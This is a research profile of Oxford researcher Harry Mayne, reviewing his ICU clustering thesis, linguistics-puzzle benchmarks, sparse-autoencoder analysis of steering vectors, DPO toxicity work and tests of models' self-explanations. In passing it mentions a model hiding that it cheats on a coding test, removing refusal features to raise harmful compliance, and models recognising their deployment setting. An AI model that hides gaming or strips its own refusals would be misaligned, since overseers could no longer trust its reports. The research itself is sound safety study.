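# Harry Mayne: a career in interpreting and testing language models

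## Training, posts and benchmark work, 2019 to 2026

Harry Mayne is a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute. He studies whether researchers can work out what happens inside language models and whether the models can reliably explain their own decisions. A language model is a neural network that is trained on text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, and mechanistic interpretability does this by examining the model's internal computations. Mayne has also helped build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule for measuring what models can do.

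Mayne took a BA in economics at Selwyn College, Cambridge, from 2019 to 2022 and an MSc in Social Data Science at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2022–23, according to his personal website, which dates from the second year of his doctorate. He stayed at the institute for the doctorate, which began in September 2023 according to the institute's profile, *Harry Mayne*, which is about as old as the website. The Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, pays for the doctorate through a scholarship that runs from 2022 to 2026.

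### The intensive-care study

Mayne's master's thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Approaches to Intensive Care Reform: Opportunities and Challenges*, won the Oxford Internet Institute's prize for the best of its year (*Introducing the 2023 MSc Thesis Prize winners*). His supervisor was Adam Mahdi, who also supervises his doctorate. Unsupervised learning means looking for structure in data without labelled answers, in this case groups of patients. People in intensive care differ widely in how much treatment they need, and some health researchers have proposed splitting a unit into subunits, each equipped for patients with a similar level of need. In 2017 Vranas and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on records from 21 hospitals in Northern California and found six groups of patients.

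In *Unsupervised Learning Approaches for Identifying ICU Patient Subgroups*, Mayne, Parsons and Mahdi (2024) repeated the Californian procedure on records from a hospital in Boston to see whether they would find the same six subgroups. They drew 5,000 intensive-care stays at random from about 73,000 and described each by 16 features, including age, severity of illness, days of sedation and where the patient went after discharge. They then used consensus clustering, running an ordinary clustering algorithm 1,000 times, each time on a random 80% of the stays and features, and looking for groupings that recurred. They tried every number of groups from two to nine.

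Splitting the patients into three groups gave stable results, but splitting them into six did not. Nearly half the patients were younger and had short stays, and almost all of them went home. A third were older and stayed longest (17 days on average), and almost all of them went on to a skilled care facility. The remaining 18% were the oldest and sickest, and three quarters of them died within 30 days of admission. Mayne and colleagues worked with an experienced intensive-care clinician to look for matches between these groups and the Californian ones. They also checked whether several Californian groups might have merged into one Boston group. They found neither, and concluded that a standard set of subunits would probably not suit every hospital.

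The finding is useful, but the test was less controlled than the paper suggests. Mayne and colleagues wanted only the data to differ between the two studies, but they could not rebuild the Californian score for patients' existing illnesses, so they substituted another. They also had to guess at the original definition of an emergency admission, and they dropped a middle category for patients who had declined some kinds of resuscitation. They expected these changes to matter little, partly because consensus clustering is robust to small changes in the features. They also acknowledged that a standard division might save resources even if it were not the best for a given hospital. An older objection applies to both studies. Several features, such as length of stay, become known only after the patient has left, so hospitals could not use them to sort patients on admission. This objection is especially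 strong for the Boston groups because they closely follow discharge destination.

### The move to language models

When the Oxford Internet Institute announced the thesis prize on 19 February 2024, it described Mayne's doctorate as being about AI for healthcare, with a particular interest in models that combine different types of medical data. The institute's later profile, from his second year, says he studies whether language models can produce reliable explanations of their own decisions, and that his motive is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Its description of his research does not mention healthcare. An undated page from his funding partnership, the Grand Union DTP's *Harry Mayne*, adds an interest in training methods that would make such explanations more trustworthy. His focus probably changed in 2024, since his first papers on language models date from that year, but the February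 notice may already have been out of date when it appeared.

Mahdi supervises the doctorate with Jakob Foerster of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Mahdi also leads the Reasoning with Machines Lab, Mayne's group at the institute. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab* describes the lab's programme as testing what models can do, finding where their reasoning fails, and studying how people rely on them.

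Mayne wrote most of his papers with other members of the lab. The Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers to explore LLM interpretability at EMNLP 2025* (2025) lists who wrote two of them. Yushi Yang, another doctoral student, led a paper with Mayne on how a common training method reduces toxic output. She also worked with him on the 2024 study of steering vectors and his 2025 study of whether models can say what would change their answers. Andrew Bean and Ryan Kearns worked on the 2025 study too, but they have mainly worked with Mayne on benchmarks. All three worked on LingOly-TOO and a large review of benchmark quality, and Bean led the original LingOly.

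### LingOly: puzzles in little-known languages

A model can score highly on a reasoning test because it reasoned, or because its training text contained the answer or something close to it. Bean, Hellsten, Mayne and colleagues created LingOly to try to distinguish between the two. They presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which selected it for an oral presentation.

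*LingOly* takes its problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver uses them to work out the vocabulary and grammar and translate new sentences. The puzzle contains everything needed, so a student with no training in linguistics can solve it. A model should have to solve it the same way if the language has little written material. According to *LingBench++* (2025), *LingOly* covers 1,133 problems in more than 90 languages, most of them with few written resources. As a control, the designers also tested models on the questions without the essential examples, so that any marks a model still earned had to come from guessing or from something it had already learned.

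Choosing rare languages gave LingOly only partial protection against prior exposure. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) examined the LingOly answers of o1, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. o1 solved 19 puzzles perfectly, but only four came from the two hardest levels, and it did well mainly on large languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. The study attributed the perfect scores to o1's exposure to those languages. That is plausible, but most of the 19 puzzles were also easy, so the pattern alone cannot show whether familiarity or easiness mattered.

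### LingOly-TOO: the same puzzles in disguise

A better test would keep the puzzle the same and remove only what makes it familiar. To do this, Khouja, Lingyi Yang and colleagues (2025) took 82 olympiad problems, removed the languages' names and other identifying clues, and replaced the letters of the foreign text with others, using rules written by hand for each problem. Their benchmark, *LingOly-TOO*, has up to six respelled versions of each problem and 6,995 small questions in total. The final version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, with Mayne sixth of nine authors.

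The rules had to be written by hand because a careless swap can ruin the puzzle. Turkish has a suffix meaning "without", like English "-less", and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it: *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. A solver is supposed to notice these four pairs. If the vowels were swapped at random, the pattern would no longer follow any natural grouping of sounds, and the puzzle might become impossible to solve. The rules therefore allow one pair to be exchanged for another but keep each pair together. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised problems and confirmed that the original reasoning still solved them.

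A model earns a mark only if its answer matches the correct one exactly. Khouja and colleagues average these marks within each question, then within each problem, then over the 82 problems, so a long problem counts no more than a short one. They tested fifteen model variants. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original spelling. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score on the altered spellings, 0.48, and scored about 0.31 on the hardest level. If only a model's lowest score across the altered spellings of each problem counts, GPT-5 falls to 0.29, which means it often solved a problem in one spelling and failed it in another.

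Khouja and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to lost knowledge of the language, and they have some good evidence. The drop was largest for well-documented languages, at about 0.59 for Japanese and Finnish and 0.57 for Italian. OpenAI's older GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the original text with the essential examples removed, against 0.02 on the disguised text. In one case it produced the right Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales". A similar drop appeared on five problems from the 2025 competition that nobody had yet put online, so memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation.

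But strange spelling is also harder for people to read. In a randomised trial with 172 participants, those given a disguised problem did 5.7% worse than those given the original. On the same six problems, the models' average fell from 0.45 to 0.37, while the models built to reason at length fell by only 5.8%, about as much as the people did. The problems were chosen to be easy enough for novices to have a chance, and the gap may well be wider on harder material. Still, it would be a mistake to blame lost knowledge for the stronger models' entire drop from 0.59 to 0.48. Khouja and colleagues also tested whether the disguise hurts models because it causes words to be split into awkward fragments before processing. Forcing a model to read letter by letter did not help, but that model scored below 0.09 even on the original text, so there was little room for any effect to show.

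### Where models stand in 2026

The paper's remark that no model scores above 0.5 applies to models of the GPT-5 generation. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, August 2026) reported a test of newer models on the five individual problems of that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, which no model could have seen. Members of the olympiad's jury marked the answers under the rubrics they use for contestants. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the lowest gold-medal score of 70.0, and would have come fourth in a field of 255. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored far lower. Even the best answers to each task from four mid-sized open models, picked by the organisers, scored 20.3 in total, below the threshold for an honourable mention.

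Sánchez and colleagues also looked for the kind of shortcut that worried the LingOly team. They removed the language's name and background from the problems and found no significant loss for any single model. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped by 3 points on the automatic score, with an interval from −15 to +10. Across models, scores clearly fell on one language, Yélî Dnye, by about 6 points. This test hid less than LingOly-TOO did, since it left the words themselves unchanged, and with five problems the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect. Still, it is hard to explain gold-medal work on unseen problems in such obscure languages by recall.

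Results on older, published puzzles are more mixed. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) gave three models 53 puzzles from the UK competition that LingOly draws on. Counting only the puzzles each model attempted, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.747, GPT-5.4 0.433 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.397, against a human baseline of 0.484. They then deleted one example from each puzzle, where possible the only one containing a word needed for a question. They told the models to answer "N/A" when they lacked the information, but the models rarely did. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on the damaged version as on the original, even though it had rated the damaged version unsolvable in a separate role as judge.

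That looks like recall, which Majmudar and Filatova treat as one of several possible explanations. A model can sometimes rebuild a missing word from its parts elsewhere in the puzzle. Chance is another possible explanation. The models answered each version only once, and most questions in a damaged puzzle were still answerable, so some ties and small gains would be expected.

### The review of benchmarks

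Mayne is the fifth-listed author of *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a broader study of whether benchmarks measure what their makers intend. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the benchmark is meant to test. About 78% of the papers defined that ability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Some of the coding involved judgement, and agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect) on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded independently.

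The review ends with eight recommendations, including defining the ability precisely, keeping unrelated skills out of the score, sampling questions that represent the task, and being open about the limits of reused material. LingOly-TOO does fairly well against these. It reuses exam questions, which the review advises against because models may have trained on them, but it disguises the questions to reduce that risk. Its strict marking also avoids giving credit for copying. Asked for "your (plural) iguana" in Ulwa, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote *kahmana* instead of *kahmanama*. Partial credit would give that answer a high score, although the grammar is wrong and most of it is the word for iguana, copied from the puzzle. Sánchez and colleagues later found the same problem when their automatic score, which gave partial credit for matching letters, came out about 13 points above the jury's marks for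 weak systems.

Mayne's second-year profile also mentions a contribution to forthcoming work on whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can do academic research.

### Current role

The profiles still list the doctorate as Mayne's main post, and his own website dates it from 2023 to 2026. Alongside it he worked for the International Growth Centre, a research organisation that advises governments on economic policy. The centre's undated staff page, *Harry Mayne*, describes him as AI consultant to the Zambia Evidence Lab, where he worked on the accuracy of survey data and on ways to raise tax revenue. The centre's *Zambia Evidence Lab* page describes the lab as an initiative of Zambia's finance ministry, supported by the centre. The consultancy appears to have ended, since the centre's *Data and AI* page, also undated but apparently more recent, lists him as a former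 AI advisor.

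## Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, 2024 to 2025

Mayne's first work on the inner workings of language models was about steering vectors, a way of controlling the models. As a model processes text, each layer computes activations, which are long lists of numbers (vectors) that later layers build on. Researchers add a steering vector to these activations to push the model towards a chosen behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. This avoids retraining the model, but nobody can tell from the numbers alone what the vector changes. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) examined whether sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, could break these vectors into understandable parts. They found two reasons why applying the tool directly gives misleading results.

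### Building a steering vector and taking it apart

Mayne and colleagues mainly studied corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They built their vectors with a standard recipe called Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses questions with two possible answers. One question tells the model that it will be less helpful to users on the free tier and asks whether it consents. One answer consents and the other refuses. The researchers add each answer's letter to the question, run the model on both versions and record the activations at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

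$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i - q_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions. For question $i$, $p_i$ is the activation at the chosen layer when the answer shows the behaviour, and $q_i$ is the activation when it does not. Subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as the wording of the question. Randomising which letter goes with the behaviour keeps the vector from capturing just the difference between "A" and "B".

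A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with a weight of zero or more. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many seem to match recognisable ideas, such as anger or weddings. An encoder computes the weights $f$, and a decoder adds the weighted features together to rebuild the activation:

$$f(a) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

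The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well the activation matches each feature, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each result by a fixed amount. The function $\sigma$ then sets low and negative results to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features.

A steering vector has as many entries as an activation, so a researcher can feed it to an SAE in the same way. Two groups had already tried this and got odd results. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda (2024) of Google DeepMind studied GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They found a single anger feature that steered better than the whole anger vector it came from. Their "wedding" vector included features for the blank spaces they had used as padding, and it steered better once they removed those features. When they rebuilt the vector from SAE features, it steered slightly worse than the original.

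In *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) studied task vectors, a kind of steering vector that gets a model to do a task without being shown examples. Rebuilding the vectors with an SAE made them worse on every task they tried, and almost completely destroyed the one for translating English into Spanish. The researchers suspected that the SAE's encoder could not handle vectors unlike those in its training data.

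### A decomposition dominated by the bias

Mayne and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used 340 pairs of corrigibility prompts, 290 to build the vector and 50 to test it. They chose layer 14, where the model's preference for the corrigible answer rose most steeply as they added more of the vector. Their SAE came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, and had 16,384 features, of which 173 were active on average.

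They gave the SAE the corrigibility vector and then a vector made entirely of zeros. The second contains no information, so any weights it receives must come from the encoder's bias. Four of the top five features were the same for both:

| Feature | Weight for the steering vector | Weight for the vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
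| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The steering vector is much smaller in magnitude than a normal activation, so $W_{\text{enc}}v$ is small and the bias dominates. Mayne and colleagues concluded that the decomposition reflects only the bias, which is a slight overstatement. The vector had some effect on the decomposition, since feature 12695 ranked third for the steering vector, at 22.64, but was not in the top five for the all-zero vector.

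Scaling the vector up to a normal length does not solve the problem, because it cannot restore the default components that activations contain regardless of the text. Along feature 4888, for example, ordinary activations are strongly negative, and the SAE has learned a large positive bias that cancels this out and keeps the feature near zero on ordinary text. Subtracting one activation from another removes the default component, so the bias has nothing to cancel and appears as a weight of about 90.

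### Negative weights

The second problem would remain even if the first were solved. Because a steering vector is a difference, it can reduce some features as well as increase others, but an SAE cannot give a feature a negative weight. Of the features that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since about half of random differences would also be negative. Better evidence comes from the 100 features with the largest average differences for each behaviour. For corrigibility and six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, between 44 and 58 of those differences were negative.

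A negative weight can also reappear as a positive weight on another feature. Feature 14004 fires on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. The SAE gives feature 14004 a weight of zero and instead gives a positive weight to feature 3517, which rarely fires on either set of prompts. The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.82 (−1 is exactly opposite).

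As a simplified example with invented weights, suppose a steering vector consists only of feature A with a weight of −5, and feature B has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with A. Suppose also that both features are directions of length one and that the encoder, ignoring its bias, measures how far the vector extends along each. The result is −5 for A, which the SAE changes to 0, and −5 × −0.82 = +4.1 for B, which it keeps. Someone reading the output would think the vector adds B, when it actually removes A.

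Mayne and colleagues considered "less A" the more natural interpretation for their own pair of features, because the prompts had activated feature 14004. But they also suggested that a steering vector may have no single correct interpretation. The same vector reduces A when added to an activation that contains A, but may increase B when added to one that doesn't, and the effect on the model's behaviour could differ between the two cases.

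The evidence comes from one small model and one SAE. The bias problem recurred for all seven behaviours, with features 4888 and 15603 always at the top, but all the tests used the same layer. Google had trained the SAE on the base version of Gemma, whereas the vectors came from the instruction-tuned version. All the corrigibility prompts were about changing how a language model behaves, so the corrigibility vector may include features about computing in general. More importantly, Mayne and colleagues did not test how well a rebuilt vector steers. They gave convincing reasons to distrust the decompositions and wrote that these problems may explain the loss of steering in the earlier work, but did not show that the problems caused it.

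### Decomposing first, then subtracting

As a remedy, they proposed running the SAE on each activation in a pair first, then subtracting one list of weights from the other. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the result can be negative. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 on the positive prompt and 7 on the negative one gets −5. If a vector built this way had the same properties as the original, its weights could be used to interpret the original. They acknowledged that each pair needs two decompositions, which leaves more room for SAE error, and they left testing the method to future work.

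Conmy and Nanda had already tried something close to this on their wedding vector. They passed both activations through the SAE and subtracted the outputs. The result steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at high and low ones. They also started from the strongest features on the positive prompt and added a few that were active only on the negative prompt. This improved the vector drastically, which supports the point about negative weights. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that, for refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, subtracting average SAE weights picked out the same two leading features as gradient pursuit, a search method that replaces the encoder.

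Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to a full test in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. They subtracted average SAE weights and kept the strongest positive and negative features. Another language model scored the steered text for the target behaviour and for coherence, and they multiplied the two scores. On Gemma 2 2B, their method averaged 0.47 over nine goals, against 0.22 for ordinary steering vectors. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the averages were 0.40 and 0.27, but ordinary vectors did best on three of the nine goals.

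This shows that the approach can produce good steering vectors but does not settle the question Mayne and colleagues asked. Soo and colleagues also removed features that fire too often and used a separate fitted model to turn their chosen features into a vector, so the gain cannot be credited to the subtraction alone. And a vector that steers better than the original does not necessarily explain how the original works. Kharlapenko and colleagues warned of the same limitation in their method, which adjusted the SAE's weights for a task vector until the vector did the task well. The adjusted vector used 8 to 15 active features instead of about 100 and performed as well as the original or better.

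Other researchers have taken up the general idea. *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (2025) used contrasting prompts to choose which SAE features to strengthen or suppress, and *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that many recent papers build steering directions from such contrasts.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead trained a small SAE, with just 16 features, on the differences between activations. This addresses the first problem because the SAE learns from the kind of vector it will later decompose. It also eases the second, since a direction that means "less of something" can become its own feature. The researchers found refusal features inside a vector meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Removing one of these at an earlier layer of Qwen2.5-7B raised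 the harmful compliance score from 0.057 to 0.352. In the other three combinations of model and layer, the gain was 0.07 or less. A dictionary this small covers only the dataset it came from, so researchers have to train and label a new one for each dataset.

### Whether SAEs are useful for steering

A feature can be easy to understand but steer a model poorly. Wu and colleagues compared steering methods in *AxBench* (2025) and found that simple methods beat SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, SAE features scored 0.191 and averaged vectors scored 0.322. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, scored 0.602, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075.

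Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Some features detect a pattern in a model's input but have little effect on its output. Amplifying a feature that fires on the word "primary" had no useful effect at lower strengths, and at high strengths it made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a "hair" feature produced fluent sentences about hair. Arad and colleagues measured how much each feature raised the probability of its associated words. After they discarded the features with little effect, the SAE score at layer 20 rose to 0.546.

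The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the scores in *AxBench*. Their own unfiltered run scored 0.293, so filtering less than doubled the score. The filtered average also appears to leave out concepts whose features failed the test, which would favor it in comparisons with other methods, though prompting still scored far higher.

Jørgensen and Hansen also defended SAEs in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), and came close to LoRA's score by using a supervised method to select and label features. The result is good, but using supervision gives up some of the original appeal of SAEs, which find features without labelled data. Zhao, Wu and colleagues instead used SAEs to clean up ordinary vectors in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, and raised steering success by 4–16%.

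In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Conmy and Nanda announced that it was deprioritising SAE research after negative results on practical tasks. Researchers were still debating the usefulness of SAEs in 2026. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether SAEs beat random baselines, both cite the announcement. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses ordinary averaged vectors on the grounds that SAE steering is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. SAEs can help with steering when researchers choose the features carefully, but the case for preferring them to simpler methods is still weak.

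### How preference training reduces toxic output

Mayne's other mechanistic paper of this period, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) without using SAEs. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Mayne was third of the five authors, and Yang presented the paper at EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, in November 2025. Andrew Lee, another author, had argued in earlier work that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by reducing the activity of a few "toxic neurons".

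Yang and colleagues tested how much of the reduction in toxicity from direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from a model's most toxic neurons. They used four models and 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons came to contribute less to toxicity, while the others contributed more.

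Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by the neuron's activation. The researchers sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, based on whether the vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away. Copying the changes in all four groups into the original model reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral 7B, and slightly less in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

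The four groups are a useful way to sort neurons, but they are not separate mechanisms. Two properties with two values each always give four groups. Yang and colleagues also left out every neuron that had changed in the wrong direction, so it is not surprising that copying the rest reproduced the effect.

A stronger test of their account used no information from the trained model. They changed the activations of roughly half the neurons by 1%, up or down depending on each neuron's group. In Mistral 7B this cut the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.125, while DPO cut it to 0.191. In Llama it only matched DPO's score of 0.241, and it reduced word overlap with real text from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO reduced it only to 0.221.

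The account also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, so they no longer fit consistently into the groups. The finding that the changes are small and widespread does not depend on the grouping. Yang and colleagues took this finding as a sign that DPO only thinly masks what a model learned earlier, so small disruptions could bring the toxic behaviour back.

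In the second year of his doctorate, Mayne wrote on his website that he still worked on mechanistic problems but that they were "less of a priority for me at the moment". He gave no reason, but by then he was mainly studying models' own explanations, which he thought could become a major tool for monitoring advanced AI.

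## Whether models can say what would change their answers, 2025

Ideally, people would test a model in every situation before trusting it, but nobody can do that for a system that accepts any request. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, a blog post about his 2025 paper of the same name, Mayne argued that explanations substitute for this exhaustive testing. A user can ask a language model for a self-explanation, which is its own account, in ordinary language, of why it gave an answer. If that account is false, the user may conclude that the model ignored an improper variable that it actually used, or that it isn't cheating on a coding test when it is.

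Mayne studied counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input used to test whether the model's answer changes too. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives a different answer when given the changed input in a fresh conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change to the input would change the answer.

Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and that the prediction would flip to low risk at 110 or below. A doctor asks the model what blood pressure would change its prediction. The answer "110" is valid and minimal. "80" is valid but reveals little about the model's threshold. "130" is invalid, and a doctor who believed it might prescribe drugs to lower the pressure slightly, which would not change the prediction. Mayne added that minimality matters less to someone who only wants a rough idea of which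 inputs would change the answer.

### A test with every possible input

Checking validity only takes a second run of the model. Minimality is harder to check, because someone has to find the smallest edit that would have worked, and there are endless ways to reword a sentence. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got round this with three small artificial tables containing every combination of a few features:

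- **Income:** age and education, 1,920 rows. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.
- **House prices:** floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 1,600 rows. The model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million.
- **Heart disease:** age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, 1,936 rows. The model predicts whether a patient has the disease.

They turned each row into a short text and recorded the model's prediction. This gave them the model's whole decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. They then asked the model to revise the row so that it would have given the opposite answer, and looked up the recorded prediction for the revised row. They compared the model only with itself, so it didn't matter whether it was right about incomes or house prices.

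They asked in two ways. The standard prompt set no limit on the size of the change. The minimal prompt requested the smallest change that would land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how they would measure size. The measure was Gower's distance:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}$$

Here $z$ is the original row, $z'$ is the revised one and $p$ is the number of features. Each difference is divided by that feature's full range, and the results are averaged. Cutting a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet, for example, uses 500 of a possible 9,500, or 0.053. Averaged over four features, the distance is 0.013. If $z^*$ is the nearest row that gets the other answer, the excess distance of a valid counterfactual is

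$$d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and 0.4 means that the model overshot by 40% of the span of the table.

### Large changes that work, small changes that fail

In the table below, the first figure in each cell comes from the standard prompt and the second from the minimal prompt. "Valid" is the percentage of counterfactuals that flipped the prediction, and "excess" is the average excess distance of those that did.

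| Model | Income: valid | Income: excess | Houses: valid | Houses: excess | Heart: valid | Heart: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 → 50 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 100 → 15 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 100 → 32 | 0.19 → 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 15 | 0.14 → 0.03 | 100 → 10 | 0.41 → 0.01 | 100 → 25 | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 → 11 | 0.11 → 0.01 | 92 → 13 | 0.35 → 0.01 | 94 → 34 | 0.41 → 0.02 |
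| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 → 10 | 0.06 → 0.01 | 78 → 21 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 91 → 25 | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 → 67 | 0.11 → 0.02 | 100 → 18 | 0.37 → 0.07 | 100 → 23 | 0.47 → 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 → 52 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 100 → 19 | 0.38 → 0.05 | 100 → 19 | 0.34 → 0.01 |
| o3 | 100 → 50 | 0.16 → 0.02 | 100 → 40 | 0.42 → 0.01 | 100 → 32 | 0.50 → 0.02 |

With the standard prompt, the models nearly always flipped their predictions, but often by making extreme changes. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the table, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This answer is valid, but someone who knew nothing about o3 could have guessed it.

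With the minimal prompt, most of the changes were too small to flip the prediction. The low excess distances in this setting overstate how well the models did, because they cover only the counterfactuals that worked, and a small edit works mainly when the original row was already close to the decision boundary. The measure also leaves out how far the failed edits fell short.

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its score, and the results loosely support this. With the minimal prompt, o3 did best of the seven models, finding the exact nearest flip 22.5% of the time on average across the three tables. But Gemma 2 27B, a much weaker model, came second with 19.1%.

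The pattern held when Mayne and colleagues reworded each of Llama's house-price prompts 20 times, and when they changed the randomness setting for the other models except o3, whose setting was fixed. It also held for Llama under three other distance measures. They describe this check as using the house-price table, but the comparison figures they give for Gower's distance are Llama's income figures, so they probably ran it on income.

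### The search for causes

Mayne and colleagues asked Llama the income question in 50 wordings, because a model whose predictions shifted whenever the question was reworded would have no fixed boundary to find. Llama's predictions were stable except in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the distance measure by asking which of four houses was closest to a given one. The three models that reason at length before answering (o3 and the two DeepSeek models) scored between 98.7% and 100%. The other four scored between 58% and 72%, where guessing would give 25%. Trouble with the measure may therefore hold back some models, but not o3. They also reported that DeepSeek-R1 70B calculated distances correctly in all the reasoning they reviewed. One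 example they print skips the final averaging step, though this doesn't change which edit is smallest.

The remaining possible explanation was that the models were poor at predicting their own answers. To find the smallest change that would alter its answer, a model must either use information about its own decision boundary or propose changes and predict its answer to each. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning about house prices and found no explicit attempt at self-prediction. The model relied on general ideas, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often wrote as if the boundary belonged to some other system.

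The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan. The model had to propose a change, imagine seeing the new data in a fresh conversation, predict its answer, adjust the change, and repeat this for at least five candidates before choosing the best. It followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance worsened slightly, from 0.025 to 0.033. The model's predictions of its own answers were often wrong, though the researchers did not measure their accuracy. These results suggest that failing to try was not the main problem, at least for this model on this table. The researchers left open whether the limitation is fundamental.

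### Training models to know themselves

Mayne and colleagues think the likely reason is that training does little to teach models about their own behavior. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text about the outside world, and later stages never reward it for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. They concluded that models probably need new training objectives that reward accurate self-prediction, and Mayne wrote that his lab was working on some.

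He was less sure about reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model tries things and is rewarded for success. A model that knows its own strengths can choose a better plan, and he suspected that the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had used some knowledge of this kind. If so, more of this training might produce self-knowledge as a by-product.

When Mayne described the results to friends, they often told him they were good news and asked him not to train models to be self-aware. He replied that the worry in AI safety is about things like a model knowing what setting it has been deployed in, which seems different from knowing what would change its own decisions. The distinction is reasonable, but whether training a model to have the second kind of knowledge also gives it the first is an empirical question. Mayne promised to check by running tests of situational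 awareness on any models trained this way.

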